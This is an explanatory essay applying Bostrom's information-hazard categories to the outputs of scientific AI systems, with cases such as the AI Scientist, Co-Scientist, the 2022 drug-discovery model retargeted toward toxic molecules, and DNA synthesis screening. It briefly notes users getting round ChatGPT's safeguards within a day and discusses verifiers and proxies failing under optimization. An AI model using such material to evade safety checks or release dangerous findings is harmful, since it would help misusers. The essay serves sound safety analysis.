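# Information hazard categories and the outputs of scientific AI systems

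## Information hazards and safety specifications

In *Information Hazards*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His examples range from the genome of a lethal pathogen to the result of a football match that Bostrom's father was hoping to watch later without knowing the score.

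Information hazards are relevant to scientific AI systems, which do research work such as forming hypotheses, designing molecules, running experiments, proving theorems or writing papers. Some of these systems control laboratory equipment and others only produce text, but all produce findings that people read. Engineers have long written rules that keep machines from overheating or striking bystanders. Keeping a true finding from helping someone who would misuse it requires a different kind of rule, and whether anyone can write one depends on how the finding would cause harm.

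### What the definition leaves out

The word "true" matters a good deal here. Bostrom set false information aside, on the ground that many of the ways it harms people are obvious: a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe will hurt those who take the drug. For scientific AI systems the restriction separates two problems that are easy to run together. When a system invents a result or misreads its own data, the trouble is unreliability, and better checking reduces it. Better checking does nothing against an information hazard and can even make one worse, since a wrong recipe for something dangerous tends to fail in the hands of whoever tries it and a corrected recipe does not. (In practice a laboratory may not know, on the day a result comes out, which of the two problems it has.)

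Bostrom also excluded commands from his definition of information hazards. When a dictator proclaims an invasion, the harm comes from the order and not from anything his listeners learn about the world. Under Bostrom's definition, whether information is a hazard also depends on one's point of view. When the police find out where a criminal is hiding and rightly arrest him, the information is a hazard for the criminal but not for society.

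The words "possible spread" widen the definition. A finding that sits unpublished on a server already counts if it might leak.

### Six modes of transfer

Bostrom sorted information hazards first by how the information passes from one party to another, and distinguished six modes: data, idea, attention, template, signaling and evocation.

A data hazard is a risk created by specific information. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, both of which are dangerous because they contain details that a reader could hardly work out alone.

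An idea hazard does not require such detail. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be enough for a suitably prepared developer to work out the rest. Bostrom also classed proof of feasibility as an idea hazard. Once somebody has shown that a thing can be done, others are more likely to try it and to succeed.

An attention hazard can arise from information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the most potent ones, and anyone who points them out shortens that search. If a government's public discussion of defense dwells on viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives. Bostrom accepted the uncomfortable corollary that the better defenders get at identifying their worst vulnerability, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention.

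A template hazard comes from a pattern that others can copy. Bostrom had in mind implicit information, such as the processes and organizational structure that give a firm an advantage over its competitors, who can imitate them even if nobody writes them down. A bad role model is also a template hazard, because people pick up one another's habits, often without noticing.

A signaling hazard arises when what people say or do reveals, or seems to reveal, some hidden quality in them; the stated content hardly matters. In Bostrom's academic example, some topics attract cranks, so a serious researcher who takes one up may look like a crank and risks an undeserved loss of reputation. Society faces the larger risk that the ablest people will avoid an important field, or study it with needless formalism and expensive equipment because cranks find those hard to mimic.

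An evocation hazard is a risk that comes from how information is presented. A vivid account of an event can trigger mental processes that a dry account of the same event does not, so two texts with the same facts may carry different risks.

Bostrom thought attention, template, signaling and evocation hazards were easy to overlook. They are also hard to cover in a rule about outputs, because a reviewer may find no dangerous facts in a document that poses one of them.

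Bostrom did not present the modes as exclusive, and his own cases fall under more than one. In one example, a government builds a database on its citizens, and a worse government elsewhere is inspired by the precedent. He classed this as both an idea hazard and an attention hazard, and also as a norm hazard (discussed below) if the second government uses the precedent as a justification. Removing one mode therefore does not make a document safe. An editor who deletes the data from a paper may leave the idea in place, and the gap may attract attention.

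### Hazards by effect

Bostrom also classified information hazards by the kind of damage they cause, in six families: risks from adversaries, risks to social organization and markets, risks of irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities, risks from information technology systems, and risks from development. Every hazard has a place in both schemes. A stolen blueprint, for example, is a data hazard by mode and may be an enemy hazard by effect. Most of the two dozen or so types in the second scheme, such as film spoilers, have little to do with research outputs, but enemy, norm and development hazards are relevant to them.

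Enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy or potential enemy grows stronger by obtaining information and so becomes more of a threat. For example, a burglar may learn where a family keeps its money and when it gets home. Military research is a larger-scale example. A country that pays for new weapons and tactics may face them in war if the results leak abroad as blueprints, ideas or templates. Bostrom argued that a country would do better to slow its research if it already leads by a wide margin and secrets leak faster as the margin widens, because further research may add little to its lead while hurrying both sides towards more destructive weapons.

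A norm hazard is the risk that information will erode a useful social norm. Many norms depend on what people expect of one another. Honest, trusting people do well in a country with little corruption but are exploited in a very corrupt one, so people decide how to act by guessing how others will act. True information that changes those guesses can move a whole society to a worse equilibrium. Bostrom included truthful reporting among the norms that careless exceptions could damage.

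He also described how true information about other people's choices can cause harm even when everyone acts on it sensibly. In his example, hundreds of fans driving to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a dim memory that points the correct way with probability 2/3. The first two cars happen to turn right. The third driver's memory favors left, but he reasons that his own memory is more likely to be wrong (1/3) than both of theirs (1/9), so he follows them. Every later driver who can see at least two cars ahead does the same. The chance that the whole convoy goes astray is therefore 1/9, and in that case the organizers cancel the festival. If thick fog had hidden the cars ahead, about two thirds of the fans would almost certainly have arrived and the festival would have gone ahead.

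Development hazard is the risk that progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who the current rivals are. Bostrom's main example is physics. Many quantum and particle physicists worked for the joy of discovery, and their results became the theoretical basis of the atomic bomb. He also included medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality, because they might lead to overpopulation, but added that such a risk does not make an advance bad on balance.

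Bostrom admitted that the border between development hazards and the adversarial types is somewhat vague. A workable test is to ask whether the danger would remain if the present enemy were gone. If it would not, it is an enemy hazard. If the technology would still invite severe accidents, or abuse by a wide range of people, it is a development hazard. Some technologies are both. For a rule on outputs, the important feature of a development hazard is that it builds up from many results and may not appear in any single paper.

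Bostrom offered a vocabulary for information hazards, but he did not estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of information, and he left policy analysis outside the scope of his paper. He noted that the best response is often to do nothing, and that when a response is needed, it need not be suppression. People can invest less in finding certain things out, choose a safer format, or release more information when the danger comes from partial knowledge. He also sketched a cautious attitude and an open one, but did not choose between them. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore means that its spread carries a risk, but does not settle whether to withhold it.

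### A narrower sense in AI risk taxonomies

Readers who know the term from work on language models probably know it with a different meaning. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, sorts 21 risks into six areas, one of which is "Information Hazards". The paper quotes Bostrom's definition, and its first examples, such as telling someone how to cover up a crime, fit that definition. But the area then covers only cases in which a model leaks or correctly infers private information, or leaks or infers other sensitive information. The paper puts help with writing code for computer viruses or weapon systems in a separate area, "Malicious Uses".

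Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) made the narrowing explicit in the peer-reviewed version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, where they traced information hazards to private or sensitive information that a model's training data contain or that the model can infer from them. As evidence, they cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that gave out phone numbers and email addresses from web pages in its training data without any malicious prompting, and the coding assistant Copilot, which leaked working API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service. At one point they relaxed Bostrom's condition that the information be true, noting that a false inference about a person's sexual orientation can lead to discrimination if others believe it.

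This usage spread. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing classifications of AI risk, took the 2022 taxonomy as its starting framework, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited in the review. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese language models, has two entries under "Information Hazards", one for leaks of personal information and one for leaks of sensitive information about organizations or governments. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings for chatbot users, still compares its own list of risks with the taxonomy. The label's meaning has also shifted further, and *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses "information hazards" for problems of factuality and misinformation, which is close to the reverse of what Bostrom meant.

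Bostrom's wider definition of "information hazard" fits the outputs of research, and the choice of definition affects which remedies apply. In the narrow sense, the hazard is a leak that starts in the training data, so Weidinger and colleagues could recommend that developers redact the data or train with differential privacy, a method that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from a dataset. Neither remedy protects against a dangerous fact that a system has newly discovered. Such a finding is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but the taxonomy would cover it, if at all, only under "Malicious Uses", and only because of what some reader intended.

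### Specification, world model and verifier

Formal safety rules come from a different literature. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of methods that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Current practice relies mainly on tests, which they argued can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its precautions within a day.

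The guarantee depends on three components. The specification defines precisely, ideally in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The verifier checks the system against the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces evidence that other people can audit. At best this evidence is a formal proof. Otherwise, it may be an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

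The world model allows a specification to refer to consequences, so a verifier can check, for example, that no movement of a robot leads to an injury. Without a world model, the verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as that a program never returns a negative dose.

The guarantee can also fail if the world model is wrong, as Dalrymple and colleagues illustrated with a calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and a proof covers n steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps but only about 37% for a thousand. Guarantees therefore weaken as the chain of events gets longer, unless the model is extremely accurate.

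Engineers already routinely write safety specifications for aircraft controllers, collision avoidance in robots and medical device software. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that other specifications are very hard to write, such as one requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the world in complicated ways, and people disagree about the edge cases of harm. The specification could instead require that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Substituting a proxy that is easier to measure is also unsafe, because the proxy may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against the proxy.

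### When every limit holds and a reader does the harm

In a fictional laboratory, an AI system searches for coatings that keep barnacles off ship hulls. Its specification requires that the reactor stay below a set temperature, that emissions stay below a set level, and that the robot arm touch only the vessels on a list. The engineers have an accurate world model of the room, and the verifier proves that the system will respect all three limits whatever experiment it plans. The system does respect them, but in a report on failed coatings it notes that a discarded compound is dangerous to people in a way nobody had recognized, and it appends the measurements. The laboratory posts the report online with all its others. Two years later, a reader in another country who had been looking for such a compound uses it to hurt people.

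The temperature, the emissions and the arm stayed within their limits throughout, and the proof was sound. The harm came through the text of the report, which none of the three clauses covers. Tightening the clauses would not have helped, because a system with no reactor or arm would trivially satisfy all three and could still reach the same conclusion by calculation alone and write the same paragraph.

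Bostrom described a related risk, that a system serves a harmful purpose by working exactly as specified, and called it an "information infrastructure misuse hazard". His example was again the government database, this time in the hands of a later, less trustworthy government. The laboratory case is worse in one respect, because a reader can misuse something the system wrote without having access to the system itself.

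In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that an AI agent might learn to do verification work while interacting only with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, and adding to a library of formal facts. They wrote that such an agent would never be exposed to actions that meaningfully influence the real world. This is plausible as a claim about an agent seizing power, but it overlooks the influence the library could have through the people who use it. Most theorems are surely harmless, but that depends on what they state, not on how well the agent is confined.

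A defender of the approach can reply that the engineers wrote a poor specification, which is partly right. Nothing in the framework limits a specification to physical variables, and Dalrymple and colleagues required the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. For automated medical research, they suggested a limit on how harmful the identified molecules may be. They also sketched a screening system that would not approve the synthesis of genetic sequences usable for pathogens or toxic substances. A clause on harmful molecules might have stopped the report on the discarded compound, but only if the verifier used a world model that already included the new measurements, because nobody knew of the danger until that day.

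Even so, such a clause describes only a molecule. To cover what a reader does with the report, the world model would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could model human behavior both accurately and in a form that humans can interpret. They instead propose that the world model contain a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier show that the specification holds for all of them. For readers of a report, the result depends on whose behavior the set includes. If it includes the behavior of one capable person who means harm, hardly any informative report on toxicity will pass, but if it leaves that person out, the proof does not cover what such a person could do with the report.

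## What scientific AI systems release, sorted by type of hazard

In the barnacle example, the harmful output was a set of measurements in a report. Real scientific AI systems also release outputs such as code, ranked hypotheses, laboratory protocols, proofs, whole papers and refusals to answer. A rule on outputs has to cover all of these, and a reader can do different things with each.

### Papers, code and reviews

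The best-known system for producing whole papers is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes how it takes a machine learning project from the first idea to a finished manuscript. A user names a subfield. The system fills an archive with ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the code, keeps notes on the results in the style of a laboratory journal, draws the plots and fills in a conference template section by section. A separate component, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews and merges them into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

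One run therefore produces ideas, code, data, a paper and a critique of the paper. To test the automated reviewer that writes the critiques, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a major conference. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from years that its training data might include and 66% on later papers. Human reviewers at a different conference had scored 66% in an earlier experiment on how consistently people judge the same submissions.

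The team submitted three of the papers, with the organizers' consent, to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations to see how people would judge them. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise.

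This is a modest achievement. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the other two papers still fell short. The team also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although nobody edited them. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who had no part in the work, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well at such a venue. According to the same article, the paper took about 15 hours to produce and cost around $140, by co-author Jeff Clune's estimate. For information hazards, the cost matters more than the scores. At $140 a paper, a laboratory can afford to produce more papers than its staff can read before release, so a dangerous paragraph may go out unnoticed.

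Lu and colleagues withdrew the paper because they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it. In Bostrom's terms, they were guarding against a norm hazard. The full paper is still available in the supplementary information to their article, and Sakana AI put its code and generated papers online, with a watermark on the papers to show where they came from. This paper reported a negative result on a machine learning question, so there was no reason to hide it. But withdrawing a dangerous paper from a venue would offer little protection if a copy stayed online.

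So far the AI Scientist runs experiments only on computers. Lu and colleagues wrote that the same "playbook" could work in other fields where machines or people can carry out the experiments and collect the data, and gave automated chemistry laboratories as an example. The method has also become easier to transfer, because the successor described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) does not need the topic-specific starting code that people wrote for the original version.

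### Hypotheses, syntheses and protocols

Other systems supply ideas and leave the laboratory work to people. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google built on its Gemini language model. A scientist types in a research goal, and a group of software agents searches the literature, proposes hypotheses, criticizes them and compares them in a tournament. Each hypothesis has a chess-style Elo rating that rises when it wins a comparison, and the agents keep revising the hypotheses for further rounds. The scientist can get a ranked list of hypotheses, a cited synthesis of earlier work, and experimental protocols.

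Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist rated the hypotheses from late in a run higher than the early ones. These self-assigned ratings are weak evidence that the later hypotheses are closer to the truth. Laboratory tests are better evidence, and some of the existing drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukemia killed leukemia cells at concentrations doctors could realistically use. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) examines what such results entitle people to claim. By its standard, they would show only that the system, with expert guidance, generated candidates that gained support in vitro (outside a living body). The same paper describes Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, which also analyzes the results of the experiments it suggests and updates its hypotheses.

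A research group had discovered how certain mobile pieces of DNA come to exist in many species of bacteria but had not yet published the answer. When the researchers gave Co-Scientist the question, it proposed the same mechanism. Withholding the answer did not prevent a system that could read the earlier literature from proposing it. The test somewhat overstates the system's ability, because the researchers already knew which question was worth asking. Someone without that hint would have faced a much longer search.

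Gottweis and colleagues include safety among the default criteria for hypotheses, along with plausibility, novelty and testability. This criterion can exclude a proposal for something dangerous, but it might not catch a harmless-looking list whose order points to something dangerous.

Companies now sell similar systems. *EvoScientist* (2026) lists several, including Novix and Hypogenic. Novix covers idea generation, literature review, experimental design and data analysis. Hypogenic holds a weekly competition and has AI agents carry out the winning ideas. A release rule at one large laboratory therefore covers only part of what these systems release.

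### Molecules, sequences, answers and refusals

In biology, the outputs are often designs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews models that generate proteins, genes and genome-length sequences, and agents that write laboratory protocols or scripts for robots. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The analysts who made that count examined 57 tools closely and found that 82.5% of them had at least one open-source component.

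Few of these outputs are dangerous, and novelty does not reliably indicate which ones are. Chan and colleagues point out that predicting a protein's function, designing a working protein, building a viable organism and producing an organism with hazardous properties are separate achievements. A new sequence may do nothing when somebody makes it. Classifying every generated sequence as a data hazard would therefore include much medical research, including designs for vaccines and diagnostic tools.

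Mathematical systems release proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. General-purpose chatbots answer questions one at a time, and sometimes decline. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a safeguard blocks a question, the refusal is still an output, and the user can draw conclusions from it.

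### The toxic-molecule list of 2022

In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone could misuse software like its own. The company's program proposes new molecules and scores them, normally with a penalty for predicted toxicity. For the talk, the company's researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours the program listed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, a result they did not want to release in full. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and many were new molecules that the program predicted to be more toxic still.

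Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the result in a 2022 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They published the reversal itself, the running time, the number of molecules and a chart of predicted toxicity, and they said that similar software was freely available. They withheld details of the approach from everyone except the journal's reviewers. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides for later talks, Ekins recalled that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission. He also recalled that the editor and reviewers then cut further details, although the authors had already censored themselves. Publication took five months.

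The researchers also limited what they found out. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line by running the program at all. They decided not to narrow the list down by computer or test anything on it. Unlike the cuts to the comment, this decision meant there was no shortlist to leak.

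The authors and editors withheld a data hazard and released an idea hazard. They could hardly have warned anyone without releasing the idea. Critics have questioned how useful the idea is. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programs have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. That is a good reason to doubt that the listed molecules, which nobody synthesized, were usable weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, makes the narrower claim that the experiment demonstrated how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program and how many candidates the search then yields. Her objection does less to answer this claim, which does not depend on the toxicity of any one molecule.

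The comment also posed an attention hazard, and its authors knew they were drawing attention. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from Lentzos's university, King's College London, presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. Ekins lists coverage in The Economist, the Washington Post and other outlets, meetings with White House officials and a telephone call from the FBI. He and his co-authors wanted to reach companies and regulators, but the newspaper coverage also reached the general public. In his slides, Ekins was still asking whether they should have published the comment.

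### Sorting the outputs

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the risks of research systems by the user's intent, by scientific domain and by what is harmed (the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy). This scheme is useful for deciding who should supervise a system but less so for deciding what to cut from a document, because it puts a table and a rumor about the same chemical in the same category, while Bostrom's modes separate them.

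| Output | Main mode | Other modes it may involve |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate molecules and sequences | Data | Idea, if the release proves that a design method works |
| Code | Data | Template, if others can adapt it to a new purpose |
| Ranked hypotheses | Idea | Attention, through the order of the list |
| Literature syntheses | Attention | Idea, if old results suggest something new when put together |
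| Proofs | Idea | Data, if the proof contains a usable procedure |
| Full papers | Data and idea | Any of the others |
| Reusable workflows | Template | Data, if worked examples come with them |
| Answers to questions | Data or idea | Attention and evocation |
| Refusals | Signaling | Attention |

Some proofs establish only that a thing exists or is possible, much like the bare demonstrations of possibility that Bostrom discussed under idea hazards. Others build the thing in steps that a reader can follow. For example, a proof that some fast method for breaking a code exists is an idea hazard, while a proof that sets out the method is also a data hazard, though the titles of the two results may look alike.

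A reviewer who checks only for unpublished information will miss the hazard in a literature synthesis, which usually contains no new facts. A report that 30 approaches failed spares an attacker those 30 attempts, but negative results are easy to overlook because they may seem useless. An automated review can also be hazardous when a flawed paper describes something dangerous, because a good list of the paper's errors helps readers correct them.

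Evocation is not listed as the main mode for any type of output in the table because any text can be vivid or dry. Templates also differ from the other modes because the useful part of a template is what remains when a reader removes the particular subject. For example, The AI Scientist's papers are about machine learning, but the order of its steps is not specific to that field.

### One finding in six versions

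A fictional case makes it possible to compare the modes while keeping the subject the same. An automated laboratory tests how long protective coatings last, and finds that a cheap household compound weakens a coating that lines storage tanks all over the country. Tank owners have good reason to want this information, because a cleaning crew might use the compound without knowing the danger. So does anyone who wants to damage a tank. The laboratory could release the finding, or something connected with it, in any of these versions:

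- Data: an exposure table that names the compound and the coating and gives the loss of strength for each concentration and time of contact.
- Idea: a single sentence which states that some cheap household compound weakens this coating, without naming the compound.
- Attention: a review of weaknesses that other researchers published long ago, with this one ranked first. (For this version, suppose that the weakness had already appeared in an old paper that hardly anyone read.)
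- Template: a workflow that finds weaknesses in any coating, from the choice of candidate compounds to the final test. It mentions neither this compound nor this coating.
- Signaling: a question-answering system that discusses every other coating freely and declines only questions about this one.
- Evocation: a vivid account of the collapse of a tank, with the noise, the flood and the night shift running for the gate. It contains no facts beyond those in a dry two-line accident notice.

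The six give a hostile reader very different amounts of help, but the classification that Tang and colleagues proposed would place them close together, as unintended consequences of harmless research on chemicals.

Someone with the exposure table doesn't need to search, while someone with only the claim still has to search but knows that the search will succeed. Suppose there are 200 household compounds to try, one of them works, and each test takes a day. Trying them in random order takes about 100 days on average and never more than 200. Without the claim, the person wouldn't know whether any of the compounds works and might sensibly give up after a week. This illustrates Bostrom's point that knowing something is feasible is itself valuable information.

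The review saves readers a different kind of work, which is testing weaknesses that were already public to find the most useful one. If it covers 50 of them and identifies that one, a reader who would have tried them in random order needs one attempt instead of about 25 on average.

The workflow is no help with this tank until someone runs it, which takes equipment and skill. But it can be reused on other coatings, so over the years it could do more damage than the table. The refusals reveal much less. A user who asks about 40 coatings and gets 39 answers learns which coating the operator worries about, but not what weakens it or whether that compound is cheap. The vivid account gives readers no new capability, but it may change their intentions or frighten tank owners into hasty repairs.

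### Where the example stretches Bostrom's terms

The data, idea and attention versions fit Bostrom's definitions closely, but the template version fits less well. The templates Bostrom had in mind, such as role models and the practices of a firm, pass on information implicitly. A written workflow is explicit, and one could call it a data hazard because it consists of specific instructions. Still, it makes sense to treat it as a template, since its danger lies in the cases to which readers will apply it later, and deleting every fact about the present coating would not make it any safer. Bostrom's formal definition is broad enough to cover a written workflow because it mentions only the presentation of a template.

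The signaling version departs further from Bostrom's categories. Bostrom placed visible concealment under attention hazard, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His signaling hazards concern a hidden quality of the sender, such as a scholar's seriousness. A refusal fits that definition only if the limits of what a system will discuss count as such a quality.

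A refusal can be labeled an attention hazard or a signaling hazard, and the two labels suggest different remedies. If the problem is attention, the operator should make refusals less conspicuous, perhaps by steering the conversation elsewhere. If it is signaling, the operator needs refusals that do not depend on the secret. For example, a system that declined questions about every tank coating would no longer single out the secret one, but it might make people curious about coatings in general, and it would be useless to the engineers who maintain tanks.

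The evocation category fits the story only if the collapse is an accident. A vivid account of sabotage would also give readers a saboteur to imitate. Bostrom discussed that danger under role models, citing studies that link press coverage of prominent suicides to later ones, and he classed a bad role model as a template hazard. Rewriting the account in dry prose would remove the evocation hazard, but readers could still imitate the saboteur.

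## The case for forbidding listed content

The exposure table is the easiest of the six versions of the tank finding to write a rule about. The operator lists the compound and the coating, and a program checks every draft against the list before anyone outside the laboratory sees it. If a draft gives figures for that pair, the program holds it back.

The main advantage of a rule against listed content is that a verifier can check a document against the list without modeling what people will do with the document. In the barnacle case, by contrast, the world model would have had to include the stranger who misused the report.

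The rule is also easy to test. Anyone with access to the list can prepare 100 drafts, put listed items in half of them and count the program's mistakes. After an incident, an auditor can look up which version of the list the laboratory used and run the suspect draft again. The verdict should be the same as the first time, which is not guaranteed when a language model is the judge. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, had language models screen protein sequences and noted that identical queries do not always return identical verdicts.

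Forbidding listed content also makes screening faster. An AI system that writes papers can easily produce more drafts than a laboratory's staff can read, but a program can check them all against a list.

Finally, the rule targets the details, which are what make a data hazard harmful. Someone who has the one-sentence claim but not the exposure table still has to search for the compound, so withholding the table keeps much of the protection even after the idea has spread. Because a list is narrow, it also leaves most of science unrestricted. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of published biomedical articles bears on catastrophic misuse. Researchers can plan around a rule that names this fraction, but under a rule against "harmful findings" they would have to guess what is forbidden.

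### Naming items: DNA synthesis screening

The most developed rule of this kind governs the sale of synthetic DNA, in which a customer sends a company a sequence and receives the molecule. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed that this technology could be used for harm, and that private groups had written screening software for voluntary use by the mid-2000s. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it is where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule, whoever or whatever designed it.

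A screening program compares short stretches of a DNA order with a database of "sequences of concern". ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department, defines these as all sequences that contribute to toxicity or the ability to cause disease, whether or not the law regulates the organism they come from. It recommends comparing stretches of 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. With four letters, there are about 10^30 possible stretches of that length, so a perfect match hardly ever happens by chance.

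The program can't require perfect matches, however, because natural variants of a gene differ in places. It therefore scores resemblance, for example by the share of letters that agree, and flags anything above a threshold. A stretch that agrees with a listed one at 45 of 50 positions scores 90%, so it would be flagged at a threshold of 80% but not at 95%. A lower threshold catches more dangerous orders but also more innocent ones, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, and no setting removes both kinds of error. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), dealt with some false alarms by exempting suppliers from verifying a customer's legitimacy for sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

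On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with NSTM-6. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the policy's terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A supplier must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a program verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences and test the programs with mock attacks, whereas the older system relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

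This is close to what someone who supports forbidding listed content would ask for. A public body maintains the list, someone other than the supplier verifies the program, and the records remain available to an auditor. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* adds that awareness of traceability deters misuse, a plausible effect that would be hard to measure.

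The weak point is coverage, because the duty to screen falls only on those who take federal money. NTI wants Congress to extend it to every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American market-access requirements could spread screening abroad through commercial incentives, without a treaty. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030 that, even if met, would leave some suppliers outside the system. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

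A laboratory could run the same comparison on the sequences and molecules that its AI system proposes, before publishing them. But a DNA supplier knows its customer and can ask what the order is for, whereas a journal article goes to everyone. The supplier can also withhold the physical DNA and reconsider later, while a laboratory that publishes a sequence by mistake cannot take it back. However, a reader of that sequence still needs somebody to make the molecule, so DNA screening provides a second barrier after publication, one that doesn't exist for dangerous code.

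### Naming outcomes: United States research policy

A rule can also name kinds of experiment or result without listing organisms or molecules. Policies on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could readily turn to harm, have worked this way for decades. The policy in force in late 2026 is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research and risky pathogens, and older documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still presented it as the White House's policy in a newsletter of November 17.

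The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by a test in two parts. The research must first involve a biological agent and seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
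- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Under the policy's definition of that phrase, the effects "could include an information hazard". So Bostrom's term now appears, undefined, in American research policy.

Earlier policies relied mainly on named agents and categories of experiment, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains. The U.S. Government describes the change as a move from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. The seven outcomes are still a list, but they can cover previously unknown organisms.

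A rule based on outcomes requires somebody to exercise judgment. A program can look up whether a sequence is in a database, but somebody has to predict whether an experiment might change an agent's host range. Research counts as having the potential for an outcome if scientists in the field would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and scientists will sometimes disagree. The lead researcher must attest in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. Uncertain cases go to the institution's own reviewers and then to a national review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Each year, that body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no problem, and an institution can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding for a violation. An auditor can check that the procedure took place, but cannot check the verdict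 the way a program checks a database match. Waiting 90 days for each uncertain case is also impractical for a system that proposes hundreds of experiments a week.

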